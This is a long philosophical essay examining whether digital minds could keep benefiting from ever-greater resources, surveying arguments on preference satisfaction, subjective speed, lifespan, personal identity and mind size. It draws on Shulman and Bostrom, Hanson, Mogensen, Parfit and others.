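In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell describes an economy in which goods become free one after another. He compares them to books. Anyone can read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so people spend their money on new books. Each good can provide at most 1 point of well-being, and one more good becomes free in each period. A person with an ordinary budget gets half a point from the goods they pay for. For a person with a budget a hundred times as large, the same equations give 5 points, so before any goods are free, the rich person has ten times the well-being of the ordinary one. After a hundred periods, free goods give each of them another 100 points, so the rich person has 105 and the ordinary person has 100.5. The gap is still 4.5 points, but that is now less than 5% of the ordinary person's well-being.

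National accounts largely miss the benefit of free goods, so Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, use choice experiments to estimate what goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras are worth to people. GDP growth can also be misread in the opposite direction, because an economy can grow fast without producing goods that use more and more resources. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* describes a hypothetical country that starts with a hundred established kinds of goods and invents one more each decade. Each new good takes 10% of spending for ten years while its sales grow by 50% a year, and then its sales level off. After a century, measured GDP is 132 times as large, but people have only 110 kinds of goods and must still pay for the same necessities.

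Virtual goods are the most obvious way to provide more enjoyment with fewer resources. Pike and DesRoches (2019), in *Virtual Consumption, Sustainability & Human Well-Being*, use the example of a trip to Japan. A traveller consumes jet fuel and food, but much of what they value is the experience, and a film or a friend's account can convey some of that. Reading about Japan is a poor substitute for going there, but a telephone call captures most of a conversation and uses a tiny fraction of the energy needed to bring two people together. Virtual goods cannot replace food for humans, whose bodies need physical nourishment.

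Digital minds would have no such bodies. They would strictly need only electricity and hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect virtual housing and transport to cost much less than the real things. A very detailed virtual world could still use a lot of computing power. But detail beyond what a mind can notice would not benefit it unless the mind became larger or cared about details it could not perceive.

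New goods might keep additional wealth useful. In *Unequal gains from product innovations*, Jaravel (2017) found that companies create more new products where demand is growing. Using US data going back to 1953, he confirmed the prediction that product variety would grow faster for high-income households. If companies keep developing products for the people whose spending is growing, the rich will continue to find new things to buy.

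Other goods are in fixed supply. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, and "the human touch". He gives about a one-in-three chance that such goods, or fixed inputs like natural resources, will permanently hold back measured growth before it has sped up more than tenfold. People could spend any amount of money on beaches and artefacts, but that does not mean these goods need many resources, since even a civilisation that turned a whole galaxy into computers would have no more original medieval manuscripts than before.

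### Minds that are easy to satisfy

Technology could also change what minds need to be happy. Besides the mind that wants fourteen stars, Shulman and Bostrom imagine one whose only preference is that someone presses a particular red button at least once.

A mind that wants little is efficient, which is different from being insatiable. Suppose an efficient mind gains 1,000 points from its first unit of resources and nothing from any further unit, while an insatiable mind gains 1 point from every unit. If there is only one unit to give, it does 1,000 times as much good for the efficient mind. With a million units each, the insatiable mind has a million points, while the efficient mind still has 1,000.

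An insatiable mind can be less efficient than a human at first. The human in the earlier example got 8 points from the first unit but could never reach 16 in total. The insatiable mind gets only 1 point from its first unit, but its total passes the human's at the sixteenth unit and stays higher. Astronomical resources would be astronomically valuable only to insatiable minds. By contrast, minds that need only a single button press make it more likely that a rich civilisation will give everyone all they want and have nearly all of its resources left over.

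A designer could also build a mind that wants as many button presses as possible. Whether this mind could have a better life than one that wants a single press depends on how satisfied preferences add up. If well-being depends on the share of a mind's wishes that come true, the mind that wants one press has a perfect life once it gets it. A mind with a billion satisfied wishes may be far better off if the number matters instead. On the first view, giving minds wishes that take many resources to satisfy would waste those resources.

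Many people will doubt that pressing a button could make anyone's life go well. Some philosophers hold that satisfying "unreasonable" preferences doesn't add to well-being. Their example, which Derek Parfit took from John Rawls, is someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Other philosophers count a preference only if the person endorses it or has suitable feelings about it.

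Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind could probably pass these tests. It could want to have its preference, and feel anxious before someone pressed the button and joyful afterwards. If the button still seems too silly, the designer could give the mind ordinary human desires, such as those for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy close equivalents of them in virtual reality.

This reply is fairly strong, but it means giving up the preferences that take the fewest resources to satisfy. A mind that wants friends needs other minds, and a mind that wants to discover how distant stars work needs real telescopes. Such lives would take more resources than a button press, though perhaps still far fewer than a human life does now. The more a mind's desires have to resemble ours to count, the more likely they are to have the same diminishing returns.

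### Pleasure without boredom

Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction rather than happiness, and that designers could free digital minds from much of the boredom and tolerance that dull repeated pleasures. They think this would be harder in humans because it might require brain surgery or extensive drug use. A radical enough change could also destroy someone's personal identity or other things people value about human nature.

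Removing boredom would make new goods less important, since people need variety partly because they tire of what they have. A mind that enjoyed a song as much on the thousandth hearing as on the first could be content with one song where a human would want a whole library. It could use more time to listen, but it would have no more use for a fortune at any given moment, because playing two copies of the song at once would not double the pleasure.

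Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts that a mind without satiation could function, because it might get stuck repeating the same pleasure. He concedes that this would not trouble a hedonist much, since a mind that repeated an intense pleasure for its whole life could have a great deal of well-being. The problem would then be practical, because someone else would have to maintain its hardware and pay for its electricity.

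A mind might also be able to move on to new activities without becoming bored. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher David Pearce, who proposed engineering biological minds to run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range from pain to pleasure. Such a mind would always feel good, but some things would feel better than others, and the differences would guide its behaviour. A drop from wonderful to very pleasant could prompt it to move on, as boredom does in humans. Nobody has built a mind like this, so it is unclear how small the differences could be before they stopped motivating it.

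On some objective list theories, a good life also needs a balance of different goods, and boredom may be partly why people seek that balance. Mathers asks why a mind that never tired of one good would pursue any other.

But people often leave something they enjoy for reasons other than boredom. Someone might leave a good party to keep a promise. A designer could give a mind a direct concern for balance, so that the more it had of one good, the more it would want the others. Each good would then have diminishing returns if the amounts of the others stayed the same.

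The mind's overall well-being could still grow in proportion to its resources. Suppose a mind's well-being is the square root of the product of its friendship and its knowledge. Doubling its knowledge alone would raise its well-being by only 41%, but doubling both goods would double its well-being. The need for balance is therefore compatible with insatiability, provided that every good on the list can keep growing. If friendship stopped growing, a hundred times as much knowledge would make the mind only ten times better off.

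## Faster and longer lives

Wealth doesn't give a human more hours in the day, but a digital mind could gain subjective time by paying for faster hardware. At a thousand times the speed of a human brain, it would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think that minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times as fast as humans, and perhaps millions. Existing minds could speed up too, so the extra years count as a benefit even on a person-affecting view.

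### What speed costs

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a society of minds copied from human brains and running on computers. He estimated that the cost of running such a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. This is because a brain's billions of slow neurons all work at once, while a single electronic processor is fast enough to simulate many neurons in turn. A mind can therefore run twice as fast on twice as many processors, with each simulating half as many neurons.

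Eventually little of the work is left to divide among components. Further speed then requires faster components instead of more of them, and the cost of each increase climbs. In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, Hanson estimated the speed at which this happens. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times as fast. If simulating one firing takes 10,000 switching cycles, a mind could run about a million times as fast as a brain before the cost started to climb. The speed of signals between neurons would allow at least the same increase, since nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times as fast. Expensive energy or cooling would make the cost start climbing at a lower speed.

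Doubling the speed of a slow digital mind less than doubles its cost. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Katja Grace explained that a mind needs about the same amount of memory at any speed. That memory costs money every calendar year, so running the mind faster spreads the cost over more subjective years.

Living fast could also be lonely. To a mind running a million times as fast as a human, one second would feel like more than eleven days, and a human friend would seem to take about two months to finish a five-second sentence. Even equally fast friends would have to live nearby, because signals between them take time. Hanson calculated that minds at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other. By the same reasoning, the limit at a million times human speed is 15 metres. Extra subjective years would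 therefore be worth most to minds that value things they can do inside computers, and less to minds that want to watch trees grow or see what a telescope finds after collecting light for a long time.

### One mind and one star

Speeding up a mind could use only a tiny fraction of astronomical resources. In 2003, Bostrom gave figures of 10⁴² operations per second for a star and 10¹⁷ for a human brain. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would need 10²³ operations per second, so one star could run 10¹⁹ such minds. At a billion times human speed, one star could still run 10¹⁶ minds if the computation needed stayed proportional to speed.

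It takes 93 doublings to get from the resources of a single brain to one person's share of the Virgo Supercluster. Speeding up a mind a millionfold would use only the first twenty. Anyone who wanted to benefit from the remaining resources would have to use them for a longer life, a larger mind or additional minds.

Bostrom's hope of "living for perhaps billions of subjective years" would also require surprisingly few resources, leaving aside the greater mental powers he hoped for. At a million times human speed, a billion subjective years would take a thousand calendar years and use one part in 10¹⁹ of a star's energy output during that time. Astronomical wealth would matter only to someone who wanted to live far longer than that.

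### Making energy last

Running a mind faster does not give it more subjective years from the same store of energy. When energy use is proportional to speed, a mind that runs twice as fast uses up its store in half the time and has the same number of experiences. Speed helps when calendar time is short, for instance if a star's light will otherwise go to waste or a disaster may be coming. A mind that is safe and can store energy gains more from a larger store than from greater speed.

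The Sun will shine for about ten billion years in total. If a civilisation could store all the energy such a star gives out, Bostrom's figures imply that it could support a human-sized mind for 10³⁵ subjective years. Ten billion people sharing the supercluster could have about 10³⁸ years each. Doubling the energy would double each person's years, so vast extra resources can keep lengthening lives long after they have stopped making minds faster.

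Physics may allow even more computation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, start from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's output could power roughly 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. That is 100,000 times Bostrom's number of operations, although a single operation may erase many bits.

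A reversible computer avoids most erasures. It can store its intermediate results, output the answer and then run its steps backwards to clear the memory. It must still erase bits to correct errors and to make room for new memories. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) showed that it also gives off some heat as it runs. The minimum heat per operation is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves this minimum. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of a wire, which heats up more when the voltage in it changes faster.

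On such hardware, a mind that ran at a tenth of the speed could live about ten times as many subjective years on the same energy, as long as erasures didn't account for most of its energy use. Its life would then last about a hundred times as long on the calendar, and it would need its hardware throughout. Running faster lowers the hardware rent for each subjective year but raises the energy cost, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. This fits Hanson's expectation that minds on reversible hardware would spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

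Large computers are also limited because heat can leave only through their surface. Earley's *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) derives a limit on computing speed that grows with volume to the power 5/6, so a reversible computer with a million times the volume could do at most about 100,000 times as much computing per second. This limit hardly matters for one human-sized mind, but it would matter for many fast minds that had to stay close together.

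### Whether a finite store could last forever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite amount of energy could support an infinite amount of subjective time. He assumed that if a living thing's temperature fell by half, it would think half as fast and use a quarter as much power, so each thought would take half as much energy. A life could then pass through stages, each at half the temperature of the one before and lasting twice as long. Every stage would contain the same amount of subjective time but use half as much energy as the previous one. If the first stage took one unit of energy, the next would take half a unit and the one after that a quarter, so the whole infinite series would take only two units.

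According to Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Dyson saw a problem with waste heat. When the temperature halves, the heat that a mind produces falls to a quarter, but the most it can radiate falls to an eighth. A very cold mind would therefore overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind thinks only part of the time but radiates heat all the time. In the example, each stage would halve both the temperature and the fraction of time awake, and would last four times as long as the one before. It would still contain the same amount of subjective time and use half as much energy.

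Krauss and Starkman argue that this plan fails. If a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, drives the expansion of the universe, space will never cool below a certain temperature. Sandberg and colleagues put this minimum at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A hibernating mind also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. A mind with finite memory must also keep erasing old information to make room for new. Krauss and Starkman conclude that any civilisation can have only a finite amount of conscious life, although beings that use energy as fast as humans do could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

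In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney reply that the universe may have no minimum temperature if whatever drives the expansion weakens over time. Dyson's plan could then work for life as a whole. But they accept that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories, and conclude that any individual is "doomed to mortality". According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson suggested getting around this limit by recording memories in the angles between objects such as stars, which could hold more and more information as the universe expanded.

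Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so Sandberg and colleagues suggested that a civilisation might do 10³⁰ times as much computing with its energy if it saved that energy for over a trillion years, until space was as cold as it would ever get. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, pointed out that this argument wrongly assumes the heat from erasing bits must go into empty space. A civilisation could instead put the heat into the colder parts of its own matter, and temperature differences within that matter could power the erasures. The limited resource is order, or negentropy, and one bit of it can be used to erase one bit of information at any temperature. Waiting therefore brings no gain until a civilisation has used up all the order in the matter it can reach.

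With this correction, a mind can't gain 10³⁰ times as many years just by waiting. To do more irreversible computing, it must control more matter, so the resources it needs still grow roughly in proportion to the length of its life.

### Whether a fast year counts as a year

Shulman and Bostrom treat subjective time as the correct measure of how much well-being a longer life adds. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists this as an open question for pleasures and pains. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that clock time may be the right measure. If so, a mind running a million times as fast as a human would get no more pleasure from a calendar year than a human who felt equally good throughout.

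Mogensen starts by separating how long an experience feels from how long a person thinks it lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must make some difference to the experience itself.

How long an experience seems to last may depend on how fast a person's thoughts move compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. Mogensen accepts that racing thoughts could explain this, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster. Faster thinking might make it worse indirectly, for example by making it feel more intense.

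Alternatively, experience may come in separate frames, like a film, and an event may feel longer the more frames it contains. Some animals see faster than humans. A light that flickers more than about 60 times a second looks steady to people, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146 times a second. But counting frames gives absurd results for a mind whose experience is continuous. If all its experience between two periods of unconsciousness counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

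Mogensen thinks more frames could make a pain worse if people are briefly unconscious between frames without noticing. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, the limit is four. A millionfold increase would be possible only if people were conscious for about a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

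A thought experiment leads many people to trust subjective time over clock time when measuring well-being. Suppose that scientists record all the activity in a woman's nervous system, from birth to death, and use the recording to simulate her life on a computer. They run the simulation once in under an hour and once over several decades. Her experiences are the same in both runs, so it seems that her life must go equally well in both.

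Mogensen replies that two experiences can differ in value even if the mind having them could not tell them apart. He imagines a mind with almost no memory, and compares it feeling a constant pain for one second with it feeling the same pain for two. Each instant of the shorter pain feels exactly like the instant twice as far into the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

This example does not settle the matter. If a computer ran both minds at the same speed, the longer pain would take twice as many steps as well as twice as much time, whereas the simulated woman's life takes the same number of steps at any speed. Someone who thinks that well-being depends on the computation can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still hold that her life goes equally well each time. Mogensen separately replies to this view that standard models of computation leave out time, whereas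 conscious experience unfolds in time.

Measuring pleasure by clock time also has the strange implication that a happy mind could slow down a thousandfold and get just as much pleasure from each calendar year, with about a thousandth of the computing. A commenter on Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that a lower clock speed only lengthens the pauses between a processor's steps. The commenter thought these pauses matter no more than time spent unconscious.

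Mogensen is also uncertain. In the summary, he gives a 10 to 30% chance that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally. If the same odds applied to digital minds, a millionfold speed-up would still multiply the expected benefit by at least a hundred thousand. Even if clock time is the right measure of pleasure, it may be the wrong measure of other goods, such as achievement. Someone who writes a thousand good books in a year has achieved far more than someone who writes one, regardless of how long the year felt.

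### Whether a long life must become boring

Models that weigh risk against longer lives often assume that additional years lose value. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to believe this in *The Makropulos Case*, a 1973 essay named after a Karel Čapek play in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir and stays 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, so she is bored, cold and indifferent, and decides to die.

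Williams thought that people have reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires. These are desires that do not depend on expecting to be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argued that someone who lived forever with the same character would eventually exhaust these desires. If their character kept changing, they could acquire new ones, but their earlier self might then have little reason to want that future.

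In 1994 the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures are repeatable. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may need to do it only once, but people return to good food, music and sex throughout their lives, if they leave some time in between. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa added in 2009 that being bored by a particular situation is different from being bored with everything, and that Williams had not shown that repetition must lead to boredom with everything. People's characters also change gradually in ordinary lives, and most twenty-year-olds would still see reaching fifty as a benefit, even though they will want different things by then.

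Digital minds might not get bored if their designers adjusted their feelings as Shulman and Bostrom propose. Williams anticipated something like this. He warned that people sometimes avoid boredom only because they don't notice or reflect enough, and that one could keep an immortal person content by removing their awareness of other possibilities. A hedonist could accept this, but anyone who values understanding for its own sake would want a mind to stay interested because it keeps finding things that deserve its attention.

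An unmodified copy of a human mind could get bored quickly. At a million times human speed, Elina's three hundred years would pass in less than three hours. Hanson expects copied minds to grow so inflexible within a few subjective centuries that they can't compete with younger ones and have to retire. He is writing about work, and a retired mind could still enjoy itself. But if enjoyment faded along with flexibility, a human mind would need a major redesign to benefit from even a millionth of the years that a star could provide.

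How many new experiences a mind could value depends on how many differences it can notice and enjoy. It would run out of time before it ran out of possible experiences, since a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than the number of seconds in 10³⁸ years. But nearly all of those states would differ in ways that nobody cares about.

### Whether it is still the same person's life

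A person who changes enough to stay interested for a million years may no longer be the person who wanted to live that long. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this problem in 1976 with Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Lewis imagined that new memories gradually replace old ones, so that at 150 Methuselah remembers almost nothing from before he was 20. He suggested that such a life might contain many overlapping persons, none of whom lasts more than about 137 years.

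In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, from continuity, which requires only an overlapping chain of connections. Methuselah at 900 is continuous with the child he was but has few direct connections to him. Parfit thought both relations matter and that connections hold to different degrees, so it may be reasonable to care less about a future self to whom one has few connections.

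If a person's connection to their future self fades over time, that could limit how much a long life is worth to them now. Suppose the connection halves every century, and they care about each century in proportion to it. Equally good centuries would then count as 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so even an endless life would be worth no more to them than two centuries at full value. Whoever lives in the thousandth century would still enjoy it as much as the first was enjoyed. But if that person is really somebody new, then on a person-affecting view their happiness gives people alive now no reason to want the resources it requires.

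Better memory would help. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster could store 10⁶¹ bits at the present temperature of space. If ten billion people shared this storage and each lived for 10³⁸ years, they would each have about 10¹³ bits, or more than a terabyte, for every year of life. A mind that kept its memories this way would need more matter the longer it lived, so it would have another use for great wealth. But a mind could remember an ancient self without sharing its hopes, so memory alone might not be enough.

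### McTaggart's oyster

Even if all the years belong to one person, it may be wrong to value a life by adding up the value of each year. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted what this method implies for very long lives in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He imagined a creature with very little consciousness, like an oyster, whose life contains slightly more pleasure than pain. If it lived long enough, he argued, its life would be more valuable than any human life of ordinary length, however good. For example, a human who lives eighty years at 100 points a year has a total of 8,000 points. An oyster that gains a thousandth of a point a year would pass that total after eight million years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he did not think that made it false.

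In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely good life, with a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. He thought the Century of Ecstasy would give him a better life, even though each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living. On this view, no quantity of minor pleasures can make up for losing the best things in life.

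It is hard to say at what point extra years stop making a life better. Suppose someone with a hundred wonderful years ahead could live twice as long, but with each year 1% less good. Most people would think this an improvement. After 900 such exchanges, the life is unimaginably long, but each year is only about a ten-thousandth as good as the original years. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the original life is better must say that at least one of the exchanges made things worse, even though each one doubled the length of the life and made its years only 1% less good.

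The disagreement affects how someone should use a large store of energy. An oyster's mind probably takes far less computing than a human's. If McTaggart was right, a person might do best to simplify their mind and use the energy to live an immensely long, dull life, provided that the simpler mind still got more pleasure from each unit of energy. If Parfit was right, they should first use as much energy as they need to keep the best things in their life, and only then try to make it longer. His example doesn't imply that a second Century of Ecstasy would be worth less than the first.

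## Larger minds and stronger experiences

Someone with more resources than they need for a long life could use the rest to enlarge their mind. A mind with a million times the hardware of a human brain might understand far more at once, or feel pleasures that no human has ever felt. Whether further growth would keep improving its life depends on how a mind's capacity for well-being grows with the computation it uses.

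### How well-being might grow with size

Shulman and Bostrom consider minds of every size, from an insect's up to one that does more computing than all humans alive today combined. Larger minds take more resources to build. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources required, the most efficient use of hardware is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. If well-being grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. It might also be that minds of about human size give the most well-being for the resources they take.

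If a mind the size of s human brains has s^p points of well-being, a human-sized mind has 1 point. The table shows the total well-being from hardware equal to a million human brains under this assumption.

| How the hardware is divided | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant mind | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| A million human-sized minds | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
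| A trillion minds, each a millionth of human size | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

What is best for a population may differ from what is best for one mind. If p is 0.5, giving all the hardware to one giant mind produces only a thousandth of the well-being that human-sized minds would have had in total, though the giant mind is a thousand times better off than it was at human size. In the economists' formula, p corresponds to 1 − γ, so a p of 0.5 means returns diminish but have no ceiling. If p is 1.5, each extra unit of hardware adds more well-being than the one before.

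Shulman and Bostrom find it "a little suspicious" to suppose that human size is best, because some threshold or kink would have to lie close to it. For example, if a mind needs a minimum size to feel anything, and its well-being then grows with the square root of any extra size, well-being per unit of hardware peaks at twice the minimum. Human size would then be best only if consciousness began at half the size of a human brain, in which case most animals would feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom allow that the coincidence would be less surprising on a theory that defines well-being by reference to human nature.

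Even if human brains were the best size, their structure would probably be wasteful. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as sighted people. Shulman and Bostrom also note that extremely simple systems seem to meet the conditions for consciousness set by many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers. If such systems could also have well-being, tiny minds might produce it most efficiently.

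### More intense pleasure

A mind could have more well-being by feeling stronger pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring. No meal or mating affects reproduction as much per second, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. If the strength of a feeling matches the strength of the behaviour it has to motivate, pain needed to be stronger. A designer of digital minds would not have this constraint and could create pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

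This is a good reason to think that human pleasure falls short of what is possible, but it has little to do with resources. Rebuilding a mind so that its best pleasures matched the worst human pains would be a one-time improvement, and might need no extra hardware. Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat the capacity for strong feelings as the result of an evolutionary trade-off, possibly limited by energy, brain architecture or development. If energy is the main limit, more resources could give a mind stronger feelings, but if the main limit is architecture, a better design would help more.

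The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether pleasure could ever be as intense as the worst pain. On one view of motivation, people mainly seek relief from needs and desires, so nothing is better than being perfectly content. Some Epicureans similarly held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Well-being would then have a ceiling, which any mind would reach once its needs were met. But a person who is already content can still delight in music they did not know they wanted to hear. To explain this, a defender of the view has to say that the person had lacked something without noticing.

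In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagined hedonium, hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, its counterpart for pain. He expected them to be equally efficient, because both feelings make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and the evolutionary reasons for stronger pain would not apply. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. He added that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant mental states might also be rarer and harder to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to injury in animals, and that artificial minds need not copy this link.

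Knutsson (2017) answered that it is unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain is. It would be just as hard to say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that someone can detect. But a machine could register a huge number of these small steps without seeming to feel anything stronger than a human does. Knutsson also noted that the most efficient hardware might produce many mild pleasures and no intense ones. Shulman's essay therefore leaves open whether a single mind would keep feeling better as its energy supply grew.

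Some human experiences seem to be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss of his epileptic episodes might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but they also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

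That is a large gap between two experiences ranked next to each other out of a whole lifetime. If intensities follow a power law, a gap this large implies that experiences above any high level of intensity are at most about twice as common as those above double that level. But people may not be able to judge such ratios accurately, and they may favour round numbers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill wonder what more complex, interconnected and powerful minds could experience, given that Russell and Dostoevsky had remarkably similar brains. But that similarity also weakens the case that stronger experiences require larger minds. If ecstasy and ordinary experience can happen in the same brain, the difference between them comes from what the brain is doing, and a designer might be able to make ecstasy normal without adding hardware.

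### More experience of the same intensity

Pleasure may have a maximum intensity, perhaps reached when it fills a mind's attention and overrides every other concern. Shulman and Bostrom suggest in a footnote that a larger mind could still contain more of this pleasure because it would be "more conscious".

It is hard to say what a greater amount of pleasure would be if the pleasure felt no stronger. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) approached this by asking whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He argued that they have two. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering. Nobody could cause new pain in an infinite universe either, because every possible brain state probably already occurs somewhere in it. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had defended the shared-experience view as part of an argument that all conscious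 life belongs to a single person.

Bostrom then imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of every wire changes nothing. Next, someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the line in every component, so that each half carries its own current, and then moves the two halves apart. There is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Bostrom concluded that the second stream appears when the insulation goes in, because only then can each half continue its own computation whatever happens to the other.

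Thicker wires would use more copper without giving a mind more pleasure. Extra hardware that repeats the same computation adds experience only if it can run independently.

Bostrom also argued that the amount of experience can be a fraction. Suppose a computer's components are partly random, but by luck they all do what reliable components would have done. It seems arbitrary to pick an exact level of randomness at which the experience vanishes. He suggested that the computer might instead produce, say, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one. More reliable components could raise this to 1, but going higher would take another independent copy.

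Bostrom set aside the question of whether the copies would benefit the original person, which depends on personal identity. He mentioned the possible view that one person could have two indistinguishable experiences at once. If that is right, someone could repeatedly double their pleasure by doubling their hardware, without noticing a difference. But if every copy is a new person, the original gains nothing.

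A larger mind could also be one connected system that does more than any of its parts could alone. Bostrom's argument does not settle whether such a mind would have more experience than a small one. The Global Priorities Institute lists related questions as open, including whether consciousness comes in degrees and whether one of two equally intense pains could be worse because it is more conscious.

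### Knowledge, friendship and achievement

Under objective list theories, a large mind could benefit in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have superhuman intellectual virtue and be morally perfect from the start, whereas every human adult has done something wrong. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, digital minds could perhaps combine these efficiently enough to keep more and deeper friendships for far longer.

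These goods differ in how much hardware they could use. A mind that never does wrong has reached the limit of one kind of moral virtue, and it might need no more computing power than a mind that often does wrong. But each extra friend is someone else to understand and remember, so a mind with a thousand times as many close friends would need much more memory. It is unclear whether the thousandth friendship would add as much to its life as the first.

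Achievement might require the most resources. Shulman and Bostrom draw on the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, who hold that the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A digital mind could pursue such projects without losing motivation or focus.

How quickly returns would fall depends on what makes a plan valuable. Suppose every goal divides into ten smaller ones. A plan with six levels of division ends in a million steps, and one with twelve levels ends in a trillion. If the value of an achievement is proportional to the number of steps, the second plan is worth a million times as much as the first. If value is proportional to the number of levels, the second plan is worth only twice as much, although it takes a million times the work. Someone who admires intricate plans could accept either rule. Most people would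 probably think a cathedral is a greater achievement than a garden shed, but few would say it is greater in proportion to the number of stones.

### What brains and AI systems suggest

Animals are the only minds of very different sizes that researchers can study. Some writers have proposed using the number of neurons in an animal's brain as a rough guide to how much its well-being counts. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so on the simplest version of this proposal, a human's well-being would count about 390 times as much as a chicken's.

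Adam Shriver examined this idea for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and rejected using neuron counts as the only measure. One argument for using them is that more neurons mean more intelligence, and more intelligence means more moral weight. But few people think a child's pain matters less because the child scores lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can tell themselves that it will soon be over.

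Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger feelings. Some studies link greater pain to larger volume in certain brain regions, but others link it to smaller volume. Brain scans cannot yet identify pain reliably across conditions, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons. The last argument is that abilities relevant to well-being require a minimum number of neurons. Shriver agreed, but the minimum may be low. Bees have relatively few neurons, yet they can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another, and they seem to play.

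Rethink Priorities also estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species. An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at any time. The researchers assumed hedonism and surveyed about a hundred traits that might indicate how strongly an animal feels, such as the complexity of its decisions and the richness of its emotions. They combined the results in several models and adjusted for the chance that the animal is not conscious. With the human range set at 1, their middle estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees and 0.002 for silkworms.

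The estimates are very uncertain. For chickens, they range from 0.002 at the 5th percentile to 0.869 at the 95th. The table shows what each estimate would imply if chickens, humans and digital minds all followed the formula s^p, where s is the number of neurons or their digital equivalent.

| Chicken's welfare range (human = 1) | Implied p | Range of a mind a million times human size |
|---|---|---|
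| 0.869 | 0.024 | 1.4 |
| 0.332 | 0.185 | 13 |
| 0.002 | 1.04 | nearly 2 million |

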